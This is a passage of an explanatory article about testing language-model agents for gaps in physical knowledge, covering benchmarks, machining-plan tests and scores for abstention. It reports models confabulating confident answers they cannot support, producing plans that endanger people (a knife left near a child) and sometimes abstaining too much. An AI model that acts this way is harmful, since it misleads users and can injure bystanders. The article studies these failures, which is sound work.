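# Detecting when a language model agent lacks the physical knowledge its task requires

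## What it means for an agent to lack physical knowledge

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions as well as words. It may call software tools, direct a robot, or write a plan that a person carries out in a workshop or laboratory. To choose well, it needs physical knowledge, which is the knowledge of objects, materials, forces, causes and its own body that it must have to predict what an action will do. A knowledge gap is a physical fact that the task depends on and that the agent neither knows nor can infer from what it has observed. People often notice their own gaps, but a language model can write a fluent plan with or without the facts it needs, so the text of the plan is a poor guide to whether the model knew them.

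### The agents

The simplest design is a text-only planner. It receives a description of the task, such as the dimensions of a steel rod and the shape to cut it into, and returns a list of steps. Its only sources of information are that description and its training.

A planner that takes images or video as well as text, and replies in text, is a vision-language model (VLM). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced one for robots in July 2026. Google Cloud's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describes a VLM that plans multi-step tasks and coordinates robots and tools. A vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot by turning images and an instruction directly into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026.

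The two kinds of model often work together. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier generation, the VLM issues the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into segments of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. Other planners write a program instead of a list. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, describes models that write scripts that call perception tools and ready-made motor routines.

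An agent's design affects how easily a tester can find gaps in its physical knowledge. A planner can state its estimate of a box's weight, which a tester can check. A VLA may not state an estimate, and then its assumption about the weight shows only in how it grips and lifts the box. Some VLAs, including the one in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, can write out reasoning before they move, which gives a tester a little more to examine.

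### Five kinds of gap

An agent may lack a general fact. A machinist who turns a long thin rod on a lathe knows that the cutting tool pushes the rod aside. If the lathe grips the rod at one end only, the free end moves by

$$\delta = \frac{F L^3}{3 E I}, \qquad I = \frac{\pi d^4}{64},$$

where $F$ is the sideways force of the tool, $L$ the length that sticks out, $d$ the rod's diameter and $E$ the stiffness of the metal. Doubling the length multiplies the bending by eight, and halving the diameter multiplies it by sixteen. Under a force of 100 newtons, a steel rod 10 mm thick bends by about a third of a millimetre if 100 mm of it sticks out, and by 2.7 mm if 200 mm does. A planner without this relation will write a cutting sequence that looks reasonable and leaves the rod too thick at its free end.

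An agent can't work out the mass of a sealed carton on a warehouse floor from general facts, because the mass is specific to that carton. Looking at it may not help either, since a carton of pillows can look exactly like a carton of books. According to the AEI Team, no single source of observation reveals all the physical conditions that matter: appearance hints at the material, motion gives evidence about hidden properties, and touch adds information about contact, force and slip.

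Sometimes an agent lacks physical knowledge because it has not looked. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a bathroom floor that may be wet. A robot that has never entered the room has no observation of the floor, even if it knows everything relevant about water and tiles.

An agent can watch a tumbling die closely and still be unable to predict the result. The die obeys ordinary mechanics, but a difference in its starting angle too small for the camera to register can change which face comes up. If each bounce multiplied an error in the angle by ten, an error of a tenth of a degree would grow to 100 degrees after three bounces. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) call this chaotic sensitivity in *TRAPSBench*, and they caution that cutting a video short does not by itself make the outcome unpredictable. For example, a ball rolling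 steadily towards the edge of a table will fall even if the video ends first.

In the last kind, the agent does not know that an action is impossible for its body, or for any body. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of putting a keyboard inside a cup and telling whether an orange smells bad, with a robot that has only a camera and a gripper. No robot could fit the keyboard in the cup, but one with a chemical sensor might be able to tell whether the orange smells bad.

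An ambiguous instruction differs from these gaps in knowledge, although tests often include both. If several wooden blocks lie on the table and someone asks for "the wooden block", measuring the blocks won't tell the agent which one to fetch, because it doesn't know which one the speaker meant. A fair check is whether an agent with perfect knowledge of physics and every measurement it could want would still have to ask. If it would, the instruction is ambiguous. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the term "underspecification uncertainty" for cases where the user has not supplied all the information or defined the task, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from gaps in the model's knowledge.

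One request can involve both problems, as when someone asks for "the bowl" to go in the microwave and one of the two bowls is metal. Test scores also combine them. Of the eight categories that Yeke and colleagues define, four concern what the speaker refers to or wants, and only two concern physical feasibility and the robot's capabilities. A total score across all eight is therefore weak evidence about physical knowledge.

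### Gaps for any observer and gaps in one model

Some gaps in an agent's physical knowledge would affect any observer with the same evidence, while others are specific to a model. Nobody can determine the mass of a sealed carton from a photograph, however much physics they know. But mechanics textbooks explain how a rod bends, and one model may get this right where another fails.

Let $W(e)$ be the set of all physical situations that fit both the evidence $e$ and the laws of physics. If the answer to a question differs between members of $W(e)$, no observer can derive the answer from $e$. If every member gives the same answer and the model still misses it, the fault is in the model. This is close to the set-based treatment of uncertainty described in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), where a prediction is definite only if every hypothesis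 that still fits the data gives that prediction.

Whether an agent lacks the knowledge it needs also depends on how precise a figure the task requires. An agent can tell from a photograph that the carton weighs less than a lorry, but not what it weighs to the nearest kilogram.

Nothing in $W(e)$ refers to a model, so a test author can label these cases in advance. Pramono and colleagues use a physics simulator to produce matched pairs of test items that differ in one respect, which makes one item answerable and the other not. For example, one video shows a collision, and the other hides it behind an opaque wall. The label follows from how they built the pair, so it holds for future models as well as current ones.

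A gap in one model comes with no such label. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) offers a definition that a tester can work with. A piece of knowledge lies outside the boundary of a model $\Theta$ if

$$P(a \mid q, \Theta) < \epsilon$$

for every wording $q$ of the question and every wording $a$ of the correct answer, with a threshold $\epsilon$ above one half. The demand for every wording is there because a model may fail when the question mentions a cantilever and succeed when it mentions a rod in a lathe. In practice nobody can try them all. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, acknowledges that testers work with a limited subset, so a finding that a model does not know something is always somewhat provisional. It also expires when the developer replaces the model.

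Scoring is further complicated because the right response can depend on the model. Every model that sees only the photograph should respond the same way when asked what the sealed carton weighs. For the rod, a model that has learned the relation should answer and one that hasn't should abstain, so marking "abstain" as the correct response for every model would penalise the competent ones. The tester therefore has to give each model questions with known answers, record which ones it gets wrong, and then check whether it abstained on those same questions.

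Surveys make similar but slightly different distinctions. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* separates "model-specific" from "model-agnostic" unknown knowledge, but its model-agnostic category covers only what no human knows. The carton's mass would not qualify, since whoever packed it may know it. For physical tasks, it makes more sense to ask what the available evidence supports. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) comes closer to this. It separates $a(x)$, the degree to which a request $x$ can be answered at all, from $c(x, y)$, the model's confidence in its own response $y$, and only $c$ depends on that response.

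The keyboard and cup example doesn't fit neatly into either category. A test author can mark the request in advance as one to refuse, because anyone who sees the two objects can tell that it won't work. But a model that goes ahead fails because it lacks something other observers have, so the failure is a gap in that model.

Most published tests of physical abstention use labels fixed in advance, because an author can produce them in bulk without running a model. An agent could do well on videos with hidden collisions and still invent an answer about the rod.

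### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Research on uncertainty has long distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that one could find out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head, while no dictionary would help them predict the coin flip.

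A standard formula, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out, splits total uncertainty into these two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, and $\theta$ ranges over the models that remain plausible given the training data. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is; an even choice between two answers has an entropy of one bit. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree.

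For a coin known to be fair, every plausible model gives heads a probability of one half, so the whole bit of uncertainty falls in the first term and is aleatoric. For "kichwa", suppose half of the plausible models assign probability 1 to "head" and the other half assign probability 1 to "tail". The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, as it is for the coin, but the whole bit is epistemic because it comes entirely from disagreement between the models.

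The formula is hard to apply to a language model. Lin and colleagues point out that the second term is zero for a deployed model because it has a single $\theta$. All of the model's uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when the model is uncertain only because it lacks a fact.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the situation. Uncertainty about a die roll is aleatoric for someone watching a video but would be epistemic for someone able to measure the die's exact state in mid-air. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves treat the distinction as dependent on context, since adding a new kind of measurement can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the distinction loses its meaning once an agent can ask questions, because asking can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible.

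*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same sort would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. This division suits physical tasks. For example, an agent can't learn the mass of a particular sealed carton from more photographs of sealed cartons, but lifting it once may be enough.

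### What an agent can do about a gap

An agent confabulates when it gives a definite answer or plan although its evidence and knowledge do not support one. A robot with only a photograph of the carton confabulates if it reports a mass of four kilograms and plans its grip accordingly. This is a confabulation even if the carton does weigh four kilograms, because the term refers to an answer's lack of support, not to whether it is wrong.

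Abstention is withholding an answer or an action, usually while stating the reason. Wen and colleagues allow for partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer but guesses anyway. Yeke and colleagues define abstention for robots as withholding execution. This is stricter in one respect, because a robot that voices doubt while lifting a carton has not abstained.

A query is the agent's request for the missing fact, whether to a person ("what is in the carton?") or to a database. (Some papers use "query" for the user's request to the model.) In deferral, the agent hands the decision to someone else, such as a warehouse worker who decides whether the carton goes on the top shelf. The agent can also measure, for instance by lifting the carton a centimetre and reading the load on its arm. Wu and colleagues regard abstention as a prerequisite for asking, since an agent has to recognise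 that it lacks the evidence before it can ask a sensible question.

### Why a wrong belief costs more in an agent

If a chatbot gives the wrong weight for a carton, the person reading the answer may doubt it before anything moves. That protection is incomplete because people do follow bad advice, and much the same is true when a person carries out a text-only planner's steps. The protection is weaker when a planner passes its instructions straight to a VLA, which receives the same instruction to lift the carton onto the top shelf whether the planner knew the weight or guessed it.

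Later steps then build on the guess. A planner that wrongly believes the carton is light may choose a weak grip, a fast lift and a flimsy shelf, and all three choices fail for the same reason. Lin and colleagues show with a two-step plan why multiplying each step's chance of success can give the wrong answer. If each step has an even chance, multiplying gives one in four. But the plan works half the time if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. Accurate confidence in each step therefore does not guarantee accurate confidence in the plan. For a physical agent, the steps often depend on a single belief about mass, friction or stiffness, so one early measurement can correct several later steps.

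The harm from a wrong belief depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistake. A robot that drops a sponge can pick it up and try again. But a planner that misjudges how far a rod bends, and orders a deeper cut to compensate, may irreversibly leave the rod too thin.

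## Finding out which physical facts the agent gets wrong

To test whether an agent notices gaps in its physical knowledge, a tester first needs questions that the agent gets wrong. Published benchmarks are a sensible place to start. They test different abilities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, so it matters how closely a benchmark resembles the agent's task.

### What the benchmarks test

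The most basic test is whether the agent can tell if an event is physically possible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests this with videos rendered in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that has a brick in the way in two of the videos. With and without the brick, the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other. Rolling straight on is impossible only when the brick is there, so a model can't do well by learning that one kind of motion looks odd. People judged 96% of the main set correctly. In mid-2025, the best language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55 to 68% on the same benchmark for classifiers trained on the internal activity of newer video models, but these models generate or encode video and don't answer questions, so the result is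 weak evidence about current agents.

*PhysBench* (2025) uses images and video to test understanding of the properties of objects and the way scenes change. The 75 VLMs it tested showed good common sense but poor physical understanding. The benchmark is now mainly a historical baseline, and *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wording of its questions lets models answer without looking at the video. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets written physics problems. Exam-style problems usually state the quantities that matter, whereas an agent in a workshop has to work out which ones matter.

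A planner often needs a number, such as the speed of a part on a conveyor. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving the model a video and one measurement in real units, from which it has to derive another. In an example on the project page (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the model is told that the billiard balls are 57.4 mm across and has to work out how fast the orange ball is moving one second into the clip. If a ball spanned 41 pixels, one pixel would correspond to 1.4 mm, and a ball that covered 300 pixels in a second would be moving at 42 cm/s. An answer's score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, that it meets, so an answer that is off by a quarter earns 70%.

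People averaged 55.6, and ChatGPT-5.1, the best of 21 models, scored 53.1. Neither score is impressive, since people were judging by eye and a model that measured the pixels could be almost exact. These models are about a year old, but the organisers of the QuantiPhy (2026) competition, which uses nearly the same questions, say the best frontier model is still more than two points behind people.

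Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on the video and the measurement they were given. When the video was removed from 161 of the questions, ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 39.0, Grok 4.1's fell from 47.5 to 44.3, and ChatGPT-5's rose from 34.2 to 50.8. A model that scores well without seeing the objects is relying on how such objects usually behave. They then restored the video and multiplied the supplied measurement by factors between 0.001 and 700. ChatGPT-5.1's score dropped to 15.4, and across the models the answers tended to stay near everyday values.

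The result with altered measurements is harder to interpret than it looks, because the scoring penalises a model that doesn't rescale its answer and gives no credit for pointing out that a measurement can't be right. A good agent would point this out, and on the project page Li and colleagues themselves fault ChatGPT-5.1 for calculating with a car length of 5,670 metres without noticing that it is absurd.

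### Chain reactions and hidden causes

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026) is probably the most useful benchmark for finding gaps in current models. Each item is a still drawing of a chain reaction. Someone pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, and the model has to predict which of the people in the scene will die. A physics simulator computes the correct answer. The 854 items form 427 matched pairs, and the two items in a pair differ slightly in one quantity that determines whether one person dies.

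In one pair of scenarios, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw whose spikes hang over person C. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes hit C, but at 1.5 squares the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain of events both times but got both outcomes wrong.

Ferrara also ran every item with hints. The strongest hint gives the calculation that decides the outcome and the quantities needed for it, but the model must still do the calculation. The table gives results for six of the 30 models on the same 124 items. The first two columns of figures cover only the person whose fate differs between the two drawings, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

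| Model | Unaided | With the calculation | Both items of a pair fully right, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (open-weight) | 55% | 80% | 10% |

These scores are for close calls. The four Claude models that answered all 854 items were right 85 to 90% of the time about the people whose fate does not change between the drawings. Ferrara did not measure human performance, so the benchmark can't show that models are worse than humans at this. The strongest hint also contains some values that a still image cannot show, such as speeds. A model could estimate many of them from the stated rules, but some of the errors made without hints may reflect limited evidence more than a shortcoming in the model.

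An agent may also need to infer an unseen cause from what it observes. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 pieces of apparatus and gave models seven pictures of the inside. For instance, the model has to use the balloons, balls and pendulums in a vehicle's cabin to infer what was done to the vehicle at each of six steps. GPT-6.1 Sol got all six steps right in 68.0% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 28.5%, and the best open-weight model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in 12.5%.

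GPT-6.1 Sol answered 83.7% of single-step questions correctly. If its errors were independent across steps, it would complete six steps only about 34% of the time ($0.837^6$). It actually did so twice as often, which suggests that its errors cluster, with the model handling some types of apparatus well at every step and others badly. It also scored 80% in thermal physics but 57.5% in electromagnetism, which is consistent with clustering. Clustering makes the errors easier for a tester to map.

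Peng and colleagues test models on a mix of abilities using real and AI-generated videos. In their October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted what would happen next in 59% of clips and what would happen under changed conditions in 50%. GPT-6 Sol scored 47% and 45%. They also asked models to rate each video's physical plausibility from 1 to 5. Some older models gave almost every video a 5, which was also the reference rating for every real video, so they appeared to judge the real ones well.

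### Two tests on machining

Benchmark questions are short, but an agent's plan may depend on dozens of physical facts at once. Two practitioners have tested this by asking models to plan how to manufacture metal parts.

Karvonen's *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025) describes a test he had run on successive models since GPT-4. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also worked as a machinist, asked each model for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a computer-controlled lathe and milling machine. The part is 3/16 inch (4.8 mm) thick and more than ten times as long, with two flat faces, threaded holes near one end and a hole drilled across it near the other. He considers it routine work for a typical machine shop.

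Versions of Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1-Pro missed obvious features of the part or invented holes, so Karvonen could not tell whether the errors in their plans came from misreading the part or from poor physical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, and only its plans were worth examining for physical errors.

The agent's most common plan for holding the part could not work. It clamped one end in a block, machined the exposed features, then turned the block 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole is in the clamped end, and turning the block doesn't uncover it.

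Gemini also didn't warn that a part this slender would bend away from the tool or vibrate against it (chatter). A common rule of thumb is to take special care once the length exceeds three times the diameter. The formula for a rod held at one end shows that a part with a length-to-diameter ratio of ten bends about 37 times as much as one of the same thickness with a ratio of three.

When Karvonen raised chatter explicitly, Gemini proposed a tailstock, which supports the workpiece by pressing on its free end. This is the textbook remedy for long parts, but the pressure can make such a thin piece of brass bow. An experienced machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick, which is 256 times as stiff, and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that thick metal supports the part next to the cut. Karvonen thinks models lack this kind of knowledge because machinists pass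 it on in person and seldom write it down. His evidence comes from one part judged by one expert, and the models he tested are now old.

*Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a 2026 test by Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, uses more systematic scoring. Andy gave models engineering drawings of two lathe parts, asked for the operations in a fixed format, and scored each plan on about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks of things like the order of operations, the tool and the dimensions. On the harder part, no run was fully correct, and models often failed to return a plan that the scoring program could score. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially prone to losing track in long reasoning.

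The models had a good deal of relevant knowledge. When Andy offered them a bar large enough to contain the part but with only 5 mm left for gripping the bar and cutting off the part, every model rejected it every time. They usually aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. A plan can still fail when the model has the relevant knowledge, because some errors were omissions of operations that the model had used correctly elsewhere, such as using the tailstock or resetting the position readout after a cut.

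Andy then let the models review their own plans. Some got no guidance, others got a sentence telling them what to check, and others got 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of this raised the scores. This suggests that a second look by the same model may not catch physical errors, although two parts are little evidence for a general rule.

### Plans that work and are dangerous

A plan can also cause harm while achieving its goal. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built a benchmark called DESPITE from 12,279 planning tasks that each contain a danger. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both meet the goal. The model is told that a child is near the table, but not that this makes the table a bad place for a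 knife. A program then checks whether the plan works and whether it triggers the danger.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of the tasks but produced a dangerous plan for over 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting produced a working plan for almost every task, and 81% of its working plans were safe, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger Llama models improved much more at planning than at avoiding danger. From the 3-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion-parameter model, the share of working plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share of plans that avoided the danger, whether or not they would run, rose only from 41% to 52%.

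The percentages overstate the danger in the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers picked these tasks for being difficult. Some of the dangers are also social, such as interrupting a church service, and have little to do with physical knowledge. If asked, the larger models would probably all agree that a knife within a child's reach is dangerous, but they may not use this fact when planning. A tester who wants to repair the agent needs to know whether it lacks the fact or fails to use it, and the pass rate alone can't settle that.

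### Finding the gaps in one model

No public benchmark covers the facts that one workshop or warehouse depends on, so the tester has to write items for the task. The tester can get the answer to each item from a measurement, a simulator or an expert, but the available evidence has to settle that answer. Otherwise a wrong reply may only show that evidence was missing. For a lathe planner, the items could ask how far rods of different proportions bend, and whether a given clamp leaves a given face exposed. Varying one quantity in steps helps, because the model may be right about stubby rods and wrong about slender ones. Matched pairs on either side of the point where a rod becomes too flexible also help, because a model that calls every rod too flexible will get one item in each pair wrong.

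The tester should then ask each item many times, each time in a fresh conversation and with some variation in wording. Bordes and colleagues found that a model could answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. They reported each model's best run, which favors the model and hides this instability. Other settings, such as reasoning effort, should match those the agent will run with. In the tests of Lin, Yang and colleagues, more reasoning effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

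The repeated answers sort the items into those the model gets reliably right, those on which it is unstable, and those it gets reliably wrong. Two or three runs are too few for this. If a model is wrong in all of $n$ runs, its true rate of correct answers could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. A reasonable compromise is to run everything five times and repeat only the items that look reliably wrong.

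A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, misread the drawing, or made an arithmetic error. To find out which, the tester supplies the fact, the correct reading of the drawing, or the arithmetic, one at a time, and checks whether the answer becomes correct.

| What the tester adds | What it suggests if the answer recovers |
|---|---|
| A pointer to the deciding step ("consider whether the rod will bend") | The model has the fact and did not think to use it |
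| An exact description of the scene in words and coordinates | The model misread the image |
| The general fact ("bending grows with the cube of the length") | The model lacks the fact or failed to recall it |
| The formula with every value filled in | The model could not find the formula or estimate the values |

If the model still gets the answer wrong when given the formula and all the values, it probably can't do the calculation or connect its result to the plan.

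Ferrara's hints follow much the same scheme. On the 124 items in the table of scores above, pointing to the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 59% to 65%, while giving the full calculation raised it to 91%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised the three Claude 5.5 models' scores by at most six points. So misreading the picture and overlooking the deciding step explain few of the errors. It is unclear whether the models lacked the formula or the values that go into it, because the full calculation supplies both. A tester can find out which by giving the formula first and the values afterwards.

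Karvonen's question about chatter prompted Gemini to give the textbook remedy, and showed that Gemini didn't know, or didn't consider, that the remedy fails on thin brass. In a case from CaveBench, reminding the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B of the relevant law would not have helped. It correctly stated that inserting a slab of insulating material makes two metal leaves close, but then took half-closed leaves as a sign that the slab was fully in.

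A hint can also reveal the answer. Ferrara guards against this by using the same calculation in both items of a pair and changing only the values, so that the outcomes are opposite. It also helps to ask the model for the supposedly missing fact on its own. If the model states the fact correctly but ignores it in the plan, the gap is in how the agent uses its knowledge, and a checklist may fix it with less effort than training.

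### Why stable errors are the hardest to catch

When an agent's answer to an item is unstable, repeated answers may differ, and a system that compares them can stop and ask. When an agent gives the same wrong figure ten times, the comparison makes the figure look well supported. The agent's stated confidence may not help either. In most cases, the four Claude models that answered all of Ferrara's items gave the deciding person a probability of death of at least 80% or at most 20%, and these confident predictions were right only 59 to 63% of the time.

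Catching an error that the model makes consistently usually takes something outside the model, such as a measurement, a person, or a simulator like the one that checks a language model's machining plans in *MillBill* (2026). The tester should therefore keep the items the model consistently gets wrong as a separate set and try every later safeguard on them, because a safeguard that performs well across all errors may be catching only those the model makes inconsistently.

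A high average score does not show whether an agent abstains or invents an answer when it lacks the knowledge. Two planners that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, even if one abstains on the remaining ten and the other invents answers. The average also does not show which questions the agent gets wrong. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compares people with V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts video, on questions about physical outcomes. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 74.2% and 73.2%, but they disagreed on 26.4% of the items. If the questions have two possible answers, about half of the model's errors were on items that people got right. A supervisor who used human intuition to predict the model's failures would miss many of those errors.

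Andy found the same problem within a single plan when he checked the agent's work. The difference between 95% and 100% usually included at least one error that would ruin the part.

A model that reasons better about physics isn't necessarily better at recognizing when it can't determine the answer. Peng and colleagues included questions whose correct answer is that the video doesn't settle the matter, for example because friction isn't visible. GPT-6 Sol averaged 63% on their reasoning tasks, against 50% for the older GPT-5.2, but it scored only 60% on the questions about what can't be determined, where GPT-5.2 scored 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 4.6 in both respects, so better reasoning doesn't always come with this decline. A model could also do well on many of these questions by choosing "indeterminate" often. Without answerable questions alongside them, as in the matched pairs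 of TRAPSBench, it is hard to tell whether a model is judging each question or is just cautious.

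## Scoring answers, abstentions and confidence

Suppose an abstention test has 100 answerable questions, which the evidence settles, and 100 unanswerable ones. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent abstains, and the false abstention rate is the same share for answerable questions. An agent that abstains on 40 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones has a recall of 40% and a false abstention rate of 5%. An agent that always abstains has a recall of 100%, and only its false abstention rate, also 100%, shows that it fails to distinguish the two kinds of question.

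The robot benchmark of Yeke and colleagues contains only instructions that call for abstention, so its abstention rate is abstention recall. They found that adding an abstention policy to the prompt raised this rate steeply, but some of the gain may come from models abstaining more often whether or not they should.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 text datasets, also measures precision, the share of the agent's abstentions that were warranted. In the example above, precision is 40 out of 45, or 89%. But precision depends on the proportion of questions that are answerable. With 1,000 answerable questions instead of 100, the same agent would wrongly abstain on 50 instead of 5, and its precision would drop to 44%.

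The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also a poor measure. On the balanced test, the selective agent scores 0.55, lower than the 0.67 of the agent that always refuses. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested seldom abstained wrongly. That is reasonable for those models, but less so for models prompted or trained to refuse more often.

### A combined score for answering and abstaining

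Pramono and colleagues combine the two abstention rates with accuracy in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{abstention recall} - \text{false abstention}).$$

Accuracy here is the share of answerable items that the agent answers correctly. With 70% accuracy, 40% recall and 5% false abstention, PECS is $0.70 \times (0.40 - 0.05) = 0.245$. A perfect agent would get 1. Always abstaining gives zero because both abstention rates are 100%. Never abstaining also gives zero, even if the agent answers every answerable question correctly. Abstaining at random gives zero too, since the two rates are then equal on average.

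Subtracting false abstention can lower a score considerably. When Pramono and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the small model Qwen3-VL 8B abstained on 29% of the answerable videos in one dataset. Multiplying its accuracy by its recall would give 0.328, but its PECS was 0.208.

Averaging PECS over several datasets usually gives a different result from multiplying the average accuracy by the average difference in abstention rates. Suppose an agent has 90% accuracy and a 10-point difference between its abstention rates on one dataset, and 50% accuracy and a 70-point difference on another. Its scores are 0.09 and 0.35, which average 0.22, but multiplying the averages gives $0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.28$. Pramono and colleagues average the scores, so their published figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.292, although multiplying its averages gives about 0.304.

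Different agents can have the same PECS. An agent with 98% accuracy and a difference of 25 points scores 0.245, and so does one with 35% accuracy and a difference of 70 points. The first is good at physics but invents answers when evidence is missing, while the second is bad at physics but good at detecting missing evidence. Testers should therefore always report the three rates with the score.

PECS also counts every abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even when the agent lacks the knowledge to answer. Suppose two planners each answer 70 of 100 answerable questions correctly and have a recall of 40% on the unanswerable ones. The first guesses wrongly on the other 30 answerable questions and scores $0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.28$. The second abstains on those 30, as we would want from a planner that doesn't know how far a rod bends, and scores only $0.70 \times (0.40 - 0.30) = 0.07$.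 So PECS suits cases where any observer would lack the information, but it can rank agents in the wrong order when the gaps are in a particular model's knowledge.

### Selective prediction

For gaps in one model, a more useful measure is how often the agent is wrong when it chooses to answer. In selective prediction, the agent gives each task a confidence score and answers only if the score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step traces the risk-coverage curve.

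Suppose an agent ranks ten tasks from most to least confident and would fail the 4th, 7th, 8th and 10th. The last column of the table shows the lowest possible risk for an agent with the same four failures, which it would reach by ranking those four tasks last.

| Tasks answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
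| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 3 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

An agent with overall accuracy $a$ that ranks its answers perfectly has zero risk until its coverage $v$ reaches $a$, and a risk of $1 - a/v$ after that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the distance from this ideal to measure how well a system picks out its own errors. At 50% coverage, the agent in the table is 20 points from the ideal.

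The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957, 1970) worked out when to reject a case if all the probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), studied which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve when it has to learn from examples. They showed that a classifier never errs if it answers only where all the hypotheses that fit its training data agree, provided the true hypothesis is among them. However, its coverage can be very low, and in the worst case it has to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), aiming for the highest coverage that keeps risk below a chosen level.

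Risk means little without coverage, since an agent can get zero risk by answering nothing. Risk is also noisy at low coverage. In the ten-task example, one more error among the first five would double it from 20% to 40%. Some papers summarize the whole risk-coverage curve by the area under it, but Rabanser and Papernot note that this favors models that are already accurate when they answer everything. A robot will run at one threshold, so its owner mostly needs to know the risk near that threshold.

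If the test includes unanswerable items, the tester has to decide in advance how to score a lucky guess. Such a guess is still a confabulation, so it makes more sense to count any definite answer to an unanswerable item as an error.

### When acting is worth the risk

The curve shows which trade-offs are available, and the choice between them depends on what a failure costs. Let a success be worth 1, let a failure cost $c$, and let abstaining be worth 0. If the chance of success is $p$, acting is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average. This is more than zero when

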